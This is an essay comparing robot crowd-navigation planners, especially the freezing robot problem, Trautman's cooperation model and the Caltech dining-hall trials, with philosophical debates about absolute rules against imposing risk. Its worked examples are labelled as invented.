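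In his thesis, Trautman goes further and claims that uncertainty about individuals has "little to do with" freezing. His argument doesn't support this, because it shows only that a robot can freeze without any uncertainty. In the 4-metre corridor, uncertainty alone was enough to block the way. Trautman also accepts that reducing uncertainty works up to a certain crowd density.

Du Toit's thesis also suggests that both causes matter. Some of his simulations include a "friendly" person whose movements depend on the robot once it comes close. The older planner predicted this response, but its forecast became so uncertain that the robot still had to pass behind the person. When the planner also took into account the measurements it would make later, the uncertainty stayed lower, and the robot could pass in front and take a shorter route.

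### Why a safe halt can still be a failure

A robot that stops in a crowd has usually hurt nobody, and its planner may have found the best option given its forecasts. Trautman still calls freezing "suboptimal", meaning that the robot had a better option. His evidence in the 2017 paper is that "the humans did fine" in the same crowds.

Pedestrians get through crowds by constantly adjusting to one another. According to a news article from Caltech, where Trautman did this work, they manage this partly through small changes of speed and direction, and Trautman's breakthrough was to realise that a robot has to forecast these adjustments in other people as well as make them itself. A person who walks towards a row of people with no gap expects them to make room, and they usually do. Trautman and Krause's method, interacting Gaussian processes, builds this expectation into the forecast. Trautman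 later tested it as part of 488 runs in a dining hall.

Trautman also warns that a robot's needless evasive moves can be dangerous, as the collision with the cafeteria wall suggests.

His claim that a usable path typically exists needs qualifying. In the 4-metre corridor, there is always free floor on both sides of the pedestrian, and the robot could use it without anyone's help. But when people walk shoulder to shoulder, there may be no path until someone moves aside, so the robot's halt is suboptimal only if people would have moved aside for it. Tracks of pedestrians making room for another pedestrian are some evidence that they would, but people may treat a robot differently, and someone looking at a phone may not notice it.

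Some engineers still prefer planners that don't rely on pedestrians' cooperation. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, examines planners that predict people's motion explicitly and planners that only bound how people could move. It does not assume in either case that people help avoid collisions, so the planners' safety does not depend on an inattentive pedestrian stepping aside. It acknowledges, however, that planners can freeze in dense crowds.

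## One corridor under three safety rules

Whether a frozen robot is in the same position as someone bound by an absolute moral rule depends on which safety rule its planner follows. A made-up example shows why. A delivery robot is halfway along a hospital corridor when a thin crowd comes towards it. For the next five seconds it can stand still, creep forward, or drive through a gap between two people and get clear of the crowd. Its planner estimates the chance of a collision for each action, first in the thin crowd and then in two thicker ones:

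| Action | Thin crowd | Risks doubled | Risks multiplied by six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stand still | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Creep forward | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Take the gap | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Standing still carries some risk because a person looking at a phone may walk into the robot. The figures are invented and much too high for a real hospital. At 0.2 per cent every five seconds, somebody would walk into a stationary robot about every 40 minutes. A real crowd also wouldn't raise all three risks by the same factor, but assuming it does keeps the arithmetic simple.

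### A ban on every risk

The strictest rule permits an action only if its collision risk is zero. It forbids all three actions in all three crowds, including standing still. The moral counterpart is zero risk tolerance, the strictest of the options Huemer considered for absolutists. Better sensors wouldn't make any action permissible, because the estimated risk would never be exactly zero. Lee-Stronach sorts the possible rules much as Huemer does, and uses the name "Paralysis Problem" only for the result of the zero-risk rule.

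The match depends on counting collisions in which a person walks into a stationary robot. If a planner counted only collisions caused by the robot's movement, standing still would have zero risk, so the robot would have one permitted action. A deontologist could similarly argue that a person who keeps still does nothing to anybody. That argument is less convincing for a robot in the middle of a corridor, because somebody put it there and a nurse who trips over it may break a wrist.

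A rule against harming people can even stop a car from braking before a crash. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes deontological ethics for machines as a set of limits on their behaviour, and cites Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a well-known example. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being. A car that applied this law literally might not brake before a crash, because braking itself would give the passengers whiplash.

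### A limit of 1 per cent

If the planner instead accepts any action with a collision risk of 1 per cent or less, both standing still and creeping pass in the thin crowd. The planner then picks the action with the better progress score, so the robot creeps. On the moral threshold view, the delivery would also have to justify a risk four times that of standing still.

As the crowd thickens, creeping is permitted until the risks reach 1.25 times their original level, and standing still is permitted until they reach five times the original level. If the risks double, the robot may only stand still.

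When the risks are six times the original figures, the constraint rules out every action, including standing still, which now has a risk of 1.2 per cent. The problem is therefore infeasible. The robot brakes and stays where it is anyway, because its programmers wrote a separate instruction for this case.

People in the corridor would see a motionless robot in both of the thicker crowds. Trautman would also call the robot frozen in both, if a usable path existed, because his definition requires only that the planner rate every way *forward* as unsafe. The paralysis objection describes a person with no permissible option at all, which matches only the robot in the thickest crowd. The robot in the other crowd is frozen but still obeys its rule.

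### Safety before progress

A planner could instead give safety lexical priority and consider progress only to break ties. A robot with this planner stands still even in the thin crowd, because 0.2 per cent is less than 0.8 per cent. Multiplying all the risks by the same number doesn't change their order, so the robot also stands still in the thicker crowds.

| Rule | Thin crowd | Risks doubled | Risks multiplied by six | Moral counterpart |
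|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk at all | Nothing permitted | Nothing permitted | Nothing permitted | Zero risk tolerance |
| Limit of 1% | Robot creeps | Robot stands still | Nothing permitted; robot brakes by a fallback rule | Threshold view |
| Safety first | Robot stands still | Robot stands still | Robot stands still | Lexical priority |

The safety-first robot always has a permitted action, so it is never paralysed in the philosophers' sense. But it moves less than the robot with the 1 per cent limit, which can creep through a thin crowd.

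Lexical priority causes less trouble when danger isn't measured in fine degrees. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) describes a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and sometimes finds people in its way. Its first priority is never to do anything dangerous, such as sounding its horn near the operating theatre. Its second is never to annoy people, and its third is to arrive without delay. For an urgent delivery to surgery, its designers can move prompt arrival above not annoying people, but avoiding danger still comes first. Because the model treats each action as either dangerous or not, several plans can tie as "not dangerous", and the robot's goal can then help decide between them.

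The safety-first robot also stands still partly because its planner looks only five seconds ahead. Suppose the crowd stays thin but keeps coming, and the risks in successive five-second periods are independent. A robot that stands still for 13 periods, or 65 seconds, runs a total risk of about 2.6 per cent. Creeping out of the crowd carries a total risk of about 3.9 per cent if it takes five periods. Taking the gap at the start gets the robot clear at a risk of 2.5 per cent. If the planner compared whole journeys, taking the gap could be the safest choice, and a safety-first rule would then require it.

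A planner that starts afresh each time can keep a robot waiting indefinitely. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a robot on a small grid with two nearly equal ways of setting off. Every time it replans, waiting one more moment scores slightly better than committing to either, so it never leaves the starting square. The paper likens this to animals that stay still out of fear when their options are nearly equal and the stakes feel high. The comparison with a moral rule fits less well here, because no rule forbids the robot to move.

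### A car behind an obstacle

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compare the costs in a car's control software with consequentialism and the constraints with deontology. They prefer to treat avoiding pedestrians as a constraint. Giving a collision with a pedestrian a cost a million times that of a sharp turn of the wheel can make the mathematics unstable and lead to extreme manoeuvres, and they think it hides the fact that avoiding the collision is simply more important than avoiding the sharp turn.

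Gerdes and Thornton simulate a car that comes up behind an obstacle blocking its lane on a two-lane road. The car can stop, cross into the oncoming lane or use the shoulder. When they program both lane boundaries as strict constraints, the car stops. They describe it as "unable to move" and point out that it has become an obstacle for the traffic behind. When they treat the boundaries as costs instead, the car can go round if the other lane is clear, or use the shoulder if that is safer.

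The stopped car resembles the corridor robot when the risks double, because stopping breaks none of its rules. Gerdes and Thornton also discuss cases where every option breaks a rule, such as when a car can avoid a crash only by crossing a double yellow line. They call these cases dilemmas and equate them with infeasible problems in mathematics. The robot faces such a problem in the thickest crowd.

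Their remedy for the stopped car doesn't work in the corridor, though. It makes the traffic rules flexible but keeps the rule against collisions strict. Drivers already bend traffic rules, for instance to pass a double-parked van, and crossing a line on an empty road endangers nobody. The corridor robot has no minor rule to relax, because the only rule stopping it is the one that protects people.

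In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) mention the freezing robot problem and say that a self-driving car has to accept some risk of collision or it will freeze. This is in effect an argument against zero risk tolerance. Poszler writes in *European Scientist* that work based on traditional ethical theories had reached a dead end, because in many traffic situations every alternative violated some ethical principle.

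A search found no earlier author who compares the freezing robot problem with the philosophers' paralysis objection, so the matches between the corridor robot's rules and the moral rules are supported only by the example itself.

### What the robot does when nothing passes

A moral theory can hold that in some situations every choice is wrong. That doesn't make the theory incomplete, though philosophers may dislike it. Programmers have to go further, because a robot with no acceptable plan is still standing or rolling in a corridor full of people, and something has to determine what its motors do next. Most planners therefore have a default action for this case, and designers have chosen very different ones.

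The planner in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* brakes as hard as it can. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues sorts its possible paths into four levels of validity and picks from the highest level available. If no path meets the maximum acceptable risk, it drops travel time and comfort and ranks paths only by a risk score, which also reflects how the risk is shared among road users. Gerdes and Thornton use a soft constraint, which works like any other constraint until the problem becomes infeasible. The software then replaces it with a very high penalty for each violation.

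In the thickest crowd, all three rules would keep the corridor robot still, because standing still has the lowest risk. But suppose a porter who can't see the robot is pushing a bed up behind it. This raises the risk of standing still from 1.2 to 6 per cent, while the risk of creeping forward remains 4.8 per cent. The braking rule would still keep the robot in place, but a rule that minimises collision risk would make it creep forward. So would a soft constraint, since creeping exceeds the limit by less and also makes progress.

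The 1 per cent limit rules out all three actions, so the designers can't use it to choose among these defaults. They would need another reason to choose braking.

One possible reason comes from the physics of cars. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a car facing an unavoidable choice between victims always takes the least risk by braking in a straight line, given how tyres grip and how little the car can know. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, reply that this fails when possible victims are at different distances from the car. They also cite Patrick Lin's objection that physics alone can't supply an ethical decision. Even if Davnall is right, her argument favours braking over swerving in an emergency and gives no reason for a delivery robot to stay in front of a hospital bed after it has stopped.

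Lee-Stronach proves a result about moral theories that explains why a fixed limit is not enough on its own. He starts from a principle he calls Moral Dominance, which says that if a person must choose between two equally beneficial acts and one is less wrongful, only the less wrongful act is permissible. Suppose the robot is moving too fast to stop and has to pass a patient on the left or the right. Both routes are equally quick, but the collision risk is 12 per cent on the left and 15 per cent on the right. Moral Dominance requires the robot to go left, but a fixed limit of 1 per cent forbids both routes. The same conflict arises for any fixed limit if two equally beneficial options both exceed it.

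A supporter of the threshold view could avoid this by letting the limit rise until the least risky option passes. Lee-Stronach says that this reply turns the view into relational absolutism, because whether an act is wrong then depends on the alternatives. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner in effect already works this way. It applies a fixed limit if some path meets it, and compares the paths with one another if none does. A deontologist could adopt the same two-stage rule, but would have to explain why the alternatives matter only when every option exceeds the limit.

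### Mistaken risks, chosen limits and people who react

The last column of the corridor table could equally describe a thicker crowd or a planner that overestimates every risk in the thin crowd by a factor of six. In the second case, the robot would freeze among people it could safely creep past, and a more accurate planner would get it moving without any change to the limit.

Errors of roughly this size do occur. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* tested a planner with a 5 per cent limit on collision risk in a set of 100 simulations with six pedestrians. A separate calculation put the highest risk on its planned paths at 0.94 per cent, less than a fifth of the limit, yet the robot still stopped temporarily in 16 per cent of the simulations. The calculation took its model of pedestrian movement as given, so it could show that the planner was overcautious but not that the model was wrong. The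 researchers leave biased predictions to future work.

The paralysis objection applies even when the risk estimates are accurate. If most frozen robots freeze because their planners overestimate risk, they are poor examples of moral paralysis, even if the rules look similar.

The collision limit also implies less than a moral threshold does. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* presents its limits of 5, 10 and 20 per cent as a proof of concept, without claiming that a 5 per cent risk is right and a 6 per cent risk is wrong. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus among road users. A town council can likewise defend a speed limit of 30 miles an hour without believing that driving at 31 is immoral in itself. Kagan's complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary is therefore much less damaging to an engineer than to a moral philosopher.

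The number is still open to moral criticism. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* reports an analysis of radiation safety by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who regards limits on each individual's dose as the deontological part of the policy. Other parts cover whether the exposure is justified and how best to balance benefit and harm. Somebody has to choose the dose limit, but it still protects each person from being sacrificed for the general good. A collision limit could protect pedestrians in the same way, and the people who set it would be answerable for it.

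If a company's robots creep through crowds 1,000 times a day, each time with a 0.8 per cent risk of collision, the company should expect about eight collisions a day, even if every robot keeps within its limit. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) argues that a risky decision can look different when we consider all the machines together instead of one at a time. When we decide how a single self-driving car should drive, we have to take the behaviour of all other cars as given, but when we decide for all of them together, we can ask which style of driving would be safest once the cars respond to one another.

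Pedestrians in the corridor can see the robot and change course. The paralysis objection usually concerns people who can do nothing about the risk, such as a sleeping man or a neighbour who doesn't know that the toaster is on. If pedestrians step aside when the robot creeps forward, the real risk of creeping may be well below 0.8 per cent. But they may also learn that it always stops, and then cut in front of it more often and keep it standing there. Geisslinger and colleagues raise a similar worry about pedestrians who run in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. They couldn't measure this effect in their tests, because the other road users in their 2,000 simulated scenarios didn't react to the car.

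## The Caltech dining hall and reliance on people making way

Simulated road users that never react can't show whether real people would make room for a robot. Trautman and his colleagues at Caltech tested this with real people by sending a robot through a university dining hall at lunchtime. In some runs, the robot's planner used a cooperation model, which predicts that people and the robot will adjust to one another to avoid colliding. The planner could then choose a path that would be safe only if people adjusted their own paths too.

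### How separate forecasts become a joint one

Trautman's cooperation model starts with a separate forecast for each person. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, which here means a probability distribution over whole paths. Given where a diner has already walked, it assigns high probability to smooth continuations and low probability to sudden zigzags. Trautman fitted it to recorded tracks of people walking. The robot also has a distribution over routes to its destination.

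These distributions alone would amount to independent prediction. Interacting Gaussian processes, as Trautman calls the model, multiply them together with one extra term:

p(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub> | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub>) · p(f<sub>R</sub> | z) · p(f<sub>1</sub> | z) · … · p(f<sub>n</sub> | z)

Here f<sub>R</sub> is a path for the robot, f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>n</sub> are paths for the n people, and z is the measurements so far. For each combination of paths, the formula multiplies together the probabilities that the robot and each person would follow their path if alone, then multiplies by ψ (psi), the interaction term. Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

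The interaction term is a product with one factor for every pair of walkers at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

The distance between the two walkers is d. Trautman set h to the closest that pedestrians normally come to each other, and α, the strength of the effect, to between 0.9 and 0.99. When two walkers are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. When they are in the same spot, it falls to 1 − α, so with α at 0.99 that combination of paths loses 99 per cent of its weight. (The main formula in the thesis leaves out the square on d, but its graph of the term includes it, as does Trautman's 2017 paper.)

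In a made-up example, a robot and a person approach each other along the middle of a corridor 2.2 metres wide. Each is half a metre wide. Going by past movement alone, the person has a 60 per cent chance of keeping to the middle and a 40 per cent chance of moving 0.4 metres to one side. The robot has a 50 per cent chance of keeping to the middle, a 35 per cent chance of moving 0.4 metres to the other side, and a 15 per cent chance of moving 0.8 metres, which would leave it 5 centimetres from the wall. With h at 0.6 metres and α at 0.99, and counting only the moment when they pass, the model gives:

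| Person | Robot | Distance between centres (m) | Probability without interaction | Interaction factor | Probability with interaction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle | Middle | 0 | 30% | 0.01 | 1% |
| Middle | Moves 0.4 m | 0.4 | 21% | 0.21 | 16% |
| Middle | Moves 0.8 m | 0.8 | 9% | 0.59 | 19% |
| Moves 0.4 m | Middle | 0.4 | 20% | 0.21 | 15% |
| Moves 0.4 m | Moves 0.4 m | 0.8 | 14% | 0.59 | 30% |
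| Moves 0.4 m | Moves 0.8 m | 1.2 | 6% | 0.87 | 19% |

The most probable combination of paths is a head-on collision without interaction, but with interaction the robot and the person each move 0.4 metres, leaving a gap of 0.3 metres between them. The planner follows the robot's path from that combination. A planner that first fixed the person's most probable path, straight down the middle, would send the robot along the wall.

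The interaction term also raises the predicted chance that the person moves aside, from 40 to 64 per cent. The person hasn't done anything new, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption that walkers avoid one another.

The chosen plan is still risky. If the robot moves 0.4 metres, the model gives about a one in three chance that the person stays in the middle and the two touch. The planner doesn't compare that chance with any collision limit. It only selects the most probable combination, and a close pass makes a combination less probable without ruling it out. In this respect the interaction term works like the collision cost λ rather than a chance constraint. In the dining hall, the software had a separate instruction to stop the robot's forward motion when a collision was imminent.

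A real planner can't list every combination of paths for a whole crowd, so Trautman's software drew random sets of paths and weighted each set by ψ. To replan about ten times a second, it considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

### Why the robot can't assume that everyone will yield

A planner could get through almost any crowd by predicting that everyone will move out of whatever path it picks. Trautman considered and rejected this approach because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd. He expected the resulting robot to be "obnoxious," overaggressive, and possibly dangerous.

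Independent prediction has the opposite fault because it assumes that only the robot will act to avoid collisions. Interacting Gaussian processes treat the robot as another walker, and the interaction potential ψ applies to its path as it does to any other walker's.

That doesn't guarantee that people and robot will yield equally. Suppose the engineers in the corridor example gave the robot a 90 per cent chance of keeping to the middle, and only 8 and 2 per cent chances of moving 0.4 and 0.8 metres. In the most probable combination, the robot would then stay in the middle and the person would move 0.4 metres, which isn't enough to keep them from touching. A walker with a narrow distribution gives way less, and engineers partly decide how narrow the robot's is, so they also affect who steps aside. Trautman's thesis recommends setting the uncertainty about the robot's destination to suit its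 task. It should be very small for a robot arm putting a rivet into an aircraft wing, and perhaps half a metre for a robot carrying plates across a cafeteria.

Trautman relies on new measurements to correct the model when somebody doesn't cooperate, perhaps because they haven't seen the robot or don't want to move. As the robot gets closer, the evidence that this person is walking straight on outweighs the initial expectation that they would make way, and the robot steers around them. Trautman reports seeing it do so in the dining hall.

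### A first test on recorded pedestrians

Before using a real robot, Trautman tried the planner on video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. He picked ten cases in which a pedestrian walked through a crowd, and gave the cooperative planner and a noncooperative one the same start and destination as the pedestrian. Over the ten runs he lists, the pedestrians' routes averaged 378 pixels, the cooperative planner's 370 and the noncooperative planner's 403.

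The noncooperative planner usually went round the outside of the crowd. Its detours kept it further from people on average, but not every time. Trautman considered a distance safe if it was more than 13 pixels, about the width of a person's shoulders. The noncooperative planner failed to keep that distance in three of the ten runs, and the cooperative planner in one.

The people in the video couldn't react to a simulated robot. They were making room for the real pedestrian, so the test showed only that the cooperative planner anticipated the opening, not whether people would have made the same room for a machine.

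### Lunchtime at Caltech

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes the field study that followed. The robot had to travel 6 metres across a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. At lunch, there were usually between five and thirty people in the area. They were heading for different counters, so they crossed the floor in every direction instead of forming steady streams.

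Three stereo cameras on the ceiling tracked everyone and sent their positions to the robot, because picking out individuals in a crowd from the robot's own height is difficult. The robot, a wheeled Pioneer 3-DX, moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second, about a quarter of walking pace. People hardly noticed it at first, so the researchers built it up to roughly the size of a human torso and added a sun hat and a tablet computer for a face.

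Over about three months they attempted around 800 runs and collected data on 488. The 488 runs covered five ways of controlling the robot:

- A noncooperative planner predicted each person's path separately and then planned the robot's path around the most likely ones (126 runs).
- A planner used interacting Gaussian processes, with one known destination for each person (89 runs).
- Another version allowed each person several possible destinations, such as the pizza counter followed by the soda fountain, which it had learned from where diners lingered (108 runs).
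- A reactive planner drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed (80 runs).
- Six people took turns steering the robot by remote control (85 runs).

The researchers could not let the robot hit anyone, so they counted expected collisions instead. Trautman walked within a few metres of the robot in every run. If it came within a metre of a person or a wall and nobody seemed to be trying to avoid a collision, he stopped it, and the run counted as unsafe. The measure therefore depended on the judgement of a man who had helped to design the cooperative planners. His presence probably also affected how the crowd behaved, as the researchers acknowledge, although he tried to keep it the same for every planner.

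### Unsafe runs with and without cooperation

By this definition, 63 per cent of the runs were unsafe when the planner allowed for multiple destinations but did not model cooperation. The figure fell to 28 per cent with cooperation alone and 19 per cent with both. So Trautman and colleagues conclude that in dense crowds, modelling cooperation matters more than predicting individuals well.

The percentages hide a difference in how crowded the runs were. The researchers sorted the runs by density, from the sparsest crowds to those standing almost shoulder to shoulder. The counts for the sparsest band here follow from the totals, since no run in it was unsafe:

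| Density band | No cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation and multiple destinations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (sparsest) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (densest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
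| All runs | 80 of 126 (63%) | 25 of 89 (28%) | 21 of 108 (19%) |

The noncooperative planner faced denser crowds more often. If the other two had met the same mix of crowds and kept their success rates in each density band, the cooperative planner would have been unsafe in about 42 per cent of runs, and the cooperative planner with multiple destinations in about 32 per cent. Both are still large improvements on the noncooperative planner's 63 per cent, but the best planner's advantage shrinks from threefold to twofold.

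Most of the cooperative planner's advantage was in moderately busy crowds. In density bands 2 to 5 combined, 46 of 78 runs were unsafe without cooperation, compared with 12 of 78 with cooperation and multiple destinations. In the two densest bands, every planner failed most of the time. There were very few runs at those densities, but even the human operators found it extremely hard to steer.

Not every unsafe run put a person in danger. The noncooperative planner often directed the robot along the edge of the room, where its steering wasn't precise enough to keep it off the walls. Trautman regards this as a form of freezing, since his definition includes needless evasive moves. But the 63 per cent figure overstates how often the robot nearly hit a diner.

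The human operators never needed an emergency stop and did better than the planners at every density. At most densities, the planner with cooperation and multiple destinations took only slightly longer than the operators to travel the 6 metres, counting only the runs it finished. Trautman's thesis reports that this planner performed comparably with the operators in crowds of nearly 1 person per square metre. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), a journal article on the same 488 runs, gives the figure as nearly 0.8. The lower figure fits the safety results better, because the thesis also reports that both planners it compares essentially cease to be safe above 0.8.

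### The planner that waited

The reactive planner most resembled the frozen robot of the earlier sections. Ten times a second, it evaluated six speeds from zero to 0.3 metres per second, predicting half a second ahead. It applied a chance constraint with ε at 0.3, discarding any speed with an estimated collision probability above that limit. It then took the fastest remaining speed, or stopped if there were none.

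The planner estimated the probability with a rough formula that treated the robot as a very small disc, so the 30 per cent limit is not a literal measure of the risk. The researchers tuned the limit to be as aggressive as possible while keeping the robot safe. None of the planner's 80 runs counts as unsafe, but it couldn't make progress through crowds with an average density above about 0.55 people per square metre, and stood still until enough people had left.

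The limit that kept the robot safe also made it wait. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, though, because the reactive planner could only drive straight ahead. The cooperative robot also kept turning on the spot when it couldn't go forward, searching for a way through. Trautman and colleagues think this helped people see what it was trying to do, whereas a robot that has stopped completely might be switched off or waiting for them. In one run, a diner noticed the turning and kept stepping in front of the robot, which the researchers came to call the "robot dance".

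### Whose caution counts

A path may exceed a limit on collision risk if people walk as they would without the robot, but stay well within it if they also try to avoid a collision.

We also have to choose between these assumptions when we set moral rules about risk. The driver going out for milk passes people who could step into the road but nearly always look first, and her risk of hitting someone is low partly because of their caution. If that caution counts in her favour, as most of us assume when we drive, an act can be permissible because other people will make it safe. A cooperation model likewise allows a robot to take risks that other people are expected to reduce.

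This assumption doesn't resolve the paralysis objection, since some risk remains however careful everyone is. It also relies on somebody to look up, slow down or step aside to keep the robot's path safe, and the collision probability doesn't include that burden. Getting out of the way once is trivial, but a person who works in a busy corridor may have to do it fifty times a day.

In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a criterion for when people may put others at risk. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but allows exceptions so that social life can go on. Under his criterion, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is an obvious candidate, because each driver endangers the others but most of them are better off than they would be if nobody drove.

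Hansson's criterion handles some of the cases that were difficult for a fixed threshold. Making toast exposes the neighbour to a tiny risk of fire, but the neighbour is free to make toast too, and both benefit from living where people can cook. Firing one of 100,000 revolvers at a sleeping man does not benefit him, however small the risk. The criterion can therefore distinguish the two cases without setting an ε.

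Hansson's view also differs from McCarthy's, on which a large enough benefit to one person can outweigh a risk to another. Hansson requires an advantage for the person at risk, so a company could not justify endangering pedestrians merely by pointing to how much its customers enjoy their deliveries.

It is hard to decide what counts as the practice. A man who never drives and lives beside a main road may gain little from driving itself, but he gains a good deal from a transport system that brings food to his local shop. The broader the description, the easier it is to say that everybody benefits. Supporters of the criterion need a way to stop people from choosing whichever description permits what they want to do.

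### Is the robot part of the arrangement?

People walking through a crowd already have an arrangement of this kind. Someone who steps aside for others can expect the same later, and everybody gets where they are going sooner. The Caltech researchers in effect asked diners to include the robot. A sign in their application to the university's ethics board told people to treat the robot as "just another Chandler" patron, Chandler being the dining hall.

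A robot can give way as a person does, but it can't be a party to the arrangement in the same sense. It doesn't benefit from arriving early or suffer from waiting, and only the person can be hurt in a collision. The parties on the robot's side are the company that runs it and whoever receives the delivery. Whether the arrangement is fair depends on what they give pedestrians in return for making way.

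People who make way for a hospital robot may benefit from it quite a lot, since a patient who moves over for one carrying blood samples may need the next delivery. On a city pavement, many of the people who make way will never order anything from the company that runs the robot. The robot could still make way for them in turn, but the delivery robots that Cheon and Shin followed in Seoul rarely did, although people nearly always moved for them. By Hansson's criterion, this arrangement is worse than the one pedestrians have with one another, even if nobody gets hurt.

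The dining hall study would also have some trouble meeting the criterion. The ethics application listed new data and progress in service robotics as the benefits, and did not mention any advantage to the diners. Signs at the entrances warned them about the robot, but the application did not provide for consent forms. However, the risk was very small, and nobody was injured. The robot was slow and had soft guards on anything that stuck out, and Trautman always had a switch to stop it. The application also included a commitment to 20 hours without a collision in a laboratory before the first tests in the dining hall.

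### People who can't step aside

Trautman's results show that a robot can often count on a lunchtime crowd at a university to make way. The diners were used to weaving round one another, and signs had told them to expect a robot, so the results do not show how often people in a hospital or on a city street would do the same. The observations in Seoul and at the airport suggest different answers, and neither study gives the probability that a particular person will make way.

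An average risk can be badly wrong for individuals. Suppose that 995 of every 1,000 people who meet a robot in a corridor step aside, and that the robot will bump into the other five. A planner that can't distinguish the two groups will estimate a collision risk of 0.5 per cent for each person, which is within a limit of 1 per cent. But the five may include a man who can't see the robot and a woman whose wheelchair has no room to turn. For them a collision is nearly certain, and the average is low because the other people can move out of the way.

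Under Hansson's criterion, the practice must work to the advantage of each person at risk, so the convenience of the other 995 isn't enough to justify it. A practice that regularly puts the same few people in danger is hard to call fair, even if its total risk is low.

The interaction term in Trautman's original model uses the same h and α for everyone. Trautman criticised this in 2017 because it ignores how flexible particular people are with one another. He defines flexibility as an agent's willingness to compromise about where it intends to go, and measures it by the spread of the predicted path. That would be an improvement, since a planner could learn that somebody is holding a steady course, but it doesn't capture whether a person is able to give way. Someone pushing a drip stand might wander a little from side to side, which would look like flexibility, and still be unable to move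 aside quickly.

New measurements can correct the forecast only if they arrive early enough. Suppose a person walking at 1.3 metres per second is 2 metres from a robot approaching at 0.3 metres per second. They will meet in 1.25 seconds, during which the robot can move at most 0.38 metres in any direction. In the corridor example, a robot that had already moved 0.4 metres aside could still avoid touching a person who stays in the middle, but a robot still in the middle would hit them. A faster robot could swerve further, but it would have less time and would hit harder.

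Engineers could instead have the planner assume cooperation only after a person has begun to move aside. Until then, the robot would slow down early in case the person walked straight on. It would then adjust to people who can't or don't want to move before coming close to hitting them. The robot would lose some of the advantage of a cooperation model, because pedestrians often make room only once somebody is clearly coming through. It would spend more time waiting in a hospital corridor.

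## Planners with a looser or more exact collision limit

Engineers can also get a waiting robot to move without assuming that people will make room for it. They can raise the collision limit ε, or keep ε the same and estimate the probability of a collision more exactly, since planners often overestimate it.

In the hospital corridor with the doubled risks, creeping forward had an estimated risk of 1.6 per cent, and the limit was 1 per cent. If the engineers raise the limit to 2 per cent, the robot creeps forward, but it now takes risks that the old limit ruled out. If the 1.6 per cent came from a rough calculation and a better one gives 0.8 per cent, the robot creeps forward with the limit still at 1 per cent.

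### Why planners overestimate risk

Akhtyamov, Kashirin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Social Robot Navigation through Constrained Optimization* that the exact probability of a collision between a robot and a pedestrian is hard to calculate, even if the planner treats both as circles. Some planners therefore use an upper bound, a figure that the true probability cannot exceed. Others draw a region that contains the pedestrian with some fixed probability, such as 95 per cent, and keep the robot out of it.

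*Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) derives an upper bound on collision risk. The robot hits a person if the person's centre comes within the sum of their two radii of the robot's centre, so the positions that count as a collision form a disc around the robot. The calculation replaces this disc with a half-plane, which is everything on the robot's side of a straight line that touches the disc's edge. The half-plane contains the whole disc, so the bound never understates the risk, but it also counts a collision if the person crosses the line ten metres to the robot's left.

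Suppose the two radii add up to 0.6 metres and the forecast has a standard deviation of 1 metre in every direction, about what the earlier corridor example gave for five seconds ahead. With a limit of 5 per cent, each method requires a different distance between the robot and the person's predicted position:

| Method | Distance required (m) | Risk at that distance if the forecast is right |
|---|---:|---:|
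| Exact probability | 1.6 | 5% |
| Half-plane bound | 2.2 | 1.6% |
| Staying out of a 95% region | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The last method is so cautious because a person who leaves the region will usually be somewhere other than where the robot is.

The required distance also depends heavily on how uncertain the forecast is. In one example from *Chance-Constrained Sampling-Based MPC for Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2025), cutting the variance of an obstacle's predicted position to a tenth halved the distance the robot had to keep, from 1.72 to 0.86 metres. According to the paper, the robot then also reacts later to a possible collision.

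Planners can overstate risk again when they combine several dangers. Under Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one bad event is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) uses this sum to approximate a limit on the total risk. For two people who each carry an independent risk of 1 per cent, the sum is 2 per cent, only slightly above the true figure of 1.99 per cent. The sum can be much less accurate when the planner adds risks across time steps. If a woman has a 1 per cent chance of veering into the robot's path and would then overlap with it for five time steps, adding up the steps counts the same collision five times and gives a risk of 5 per cent.

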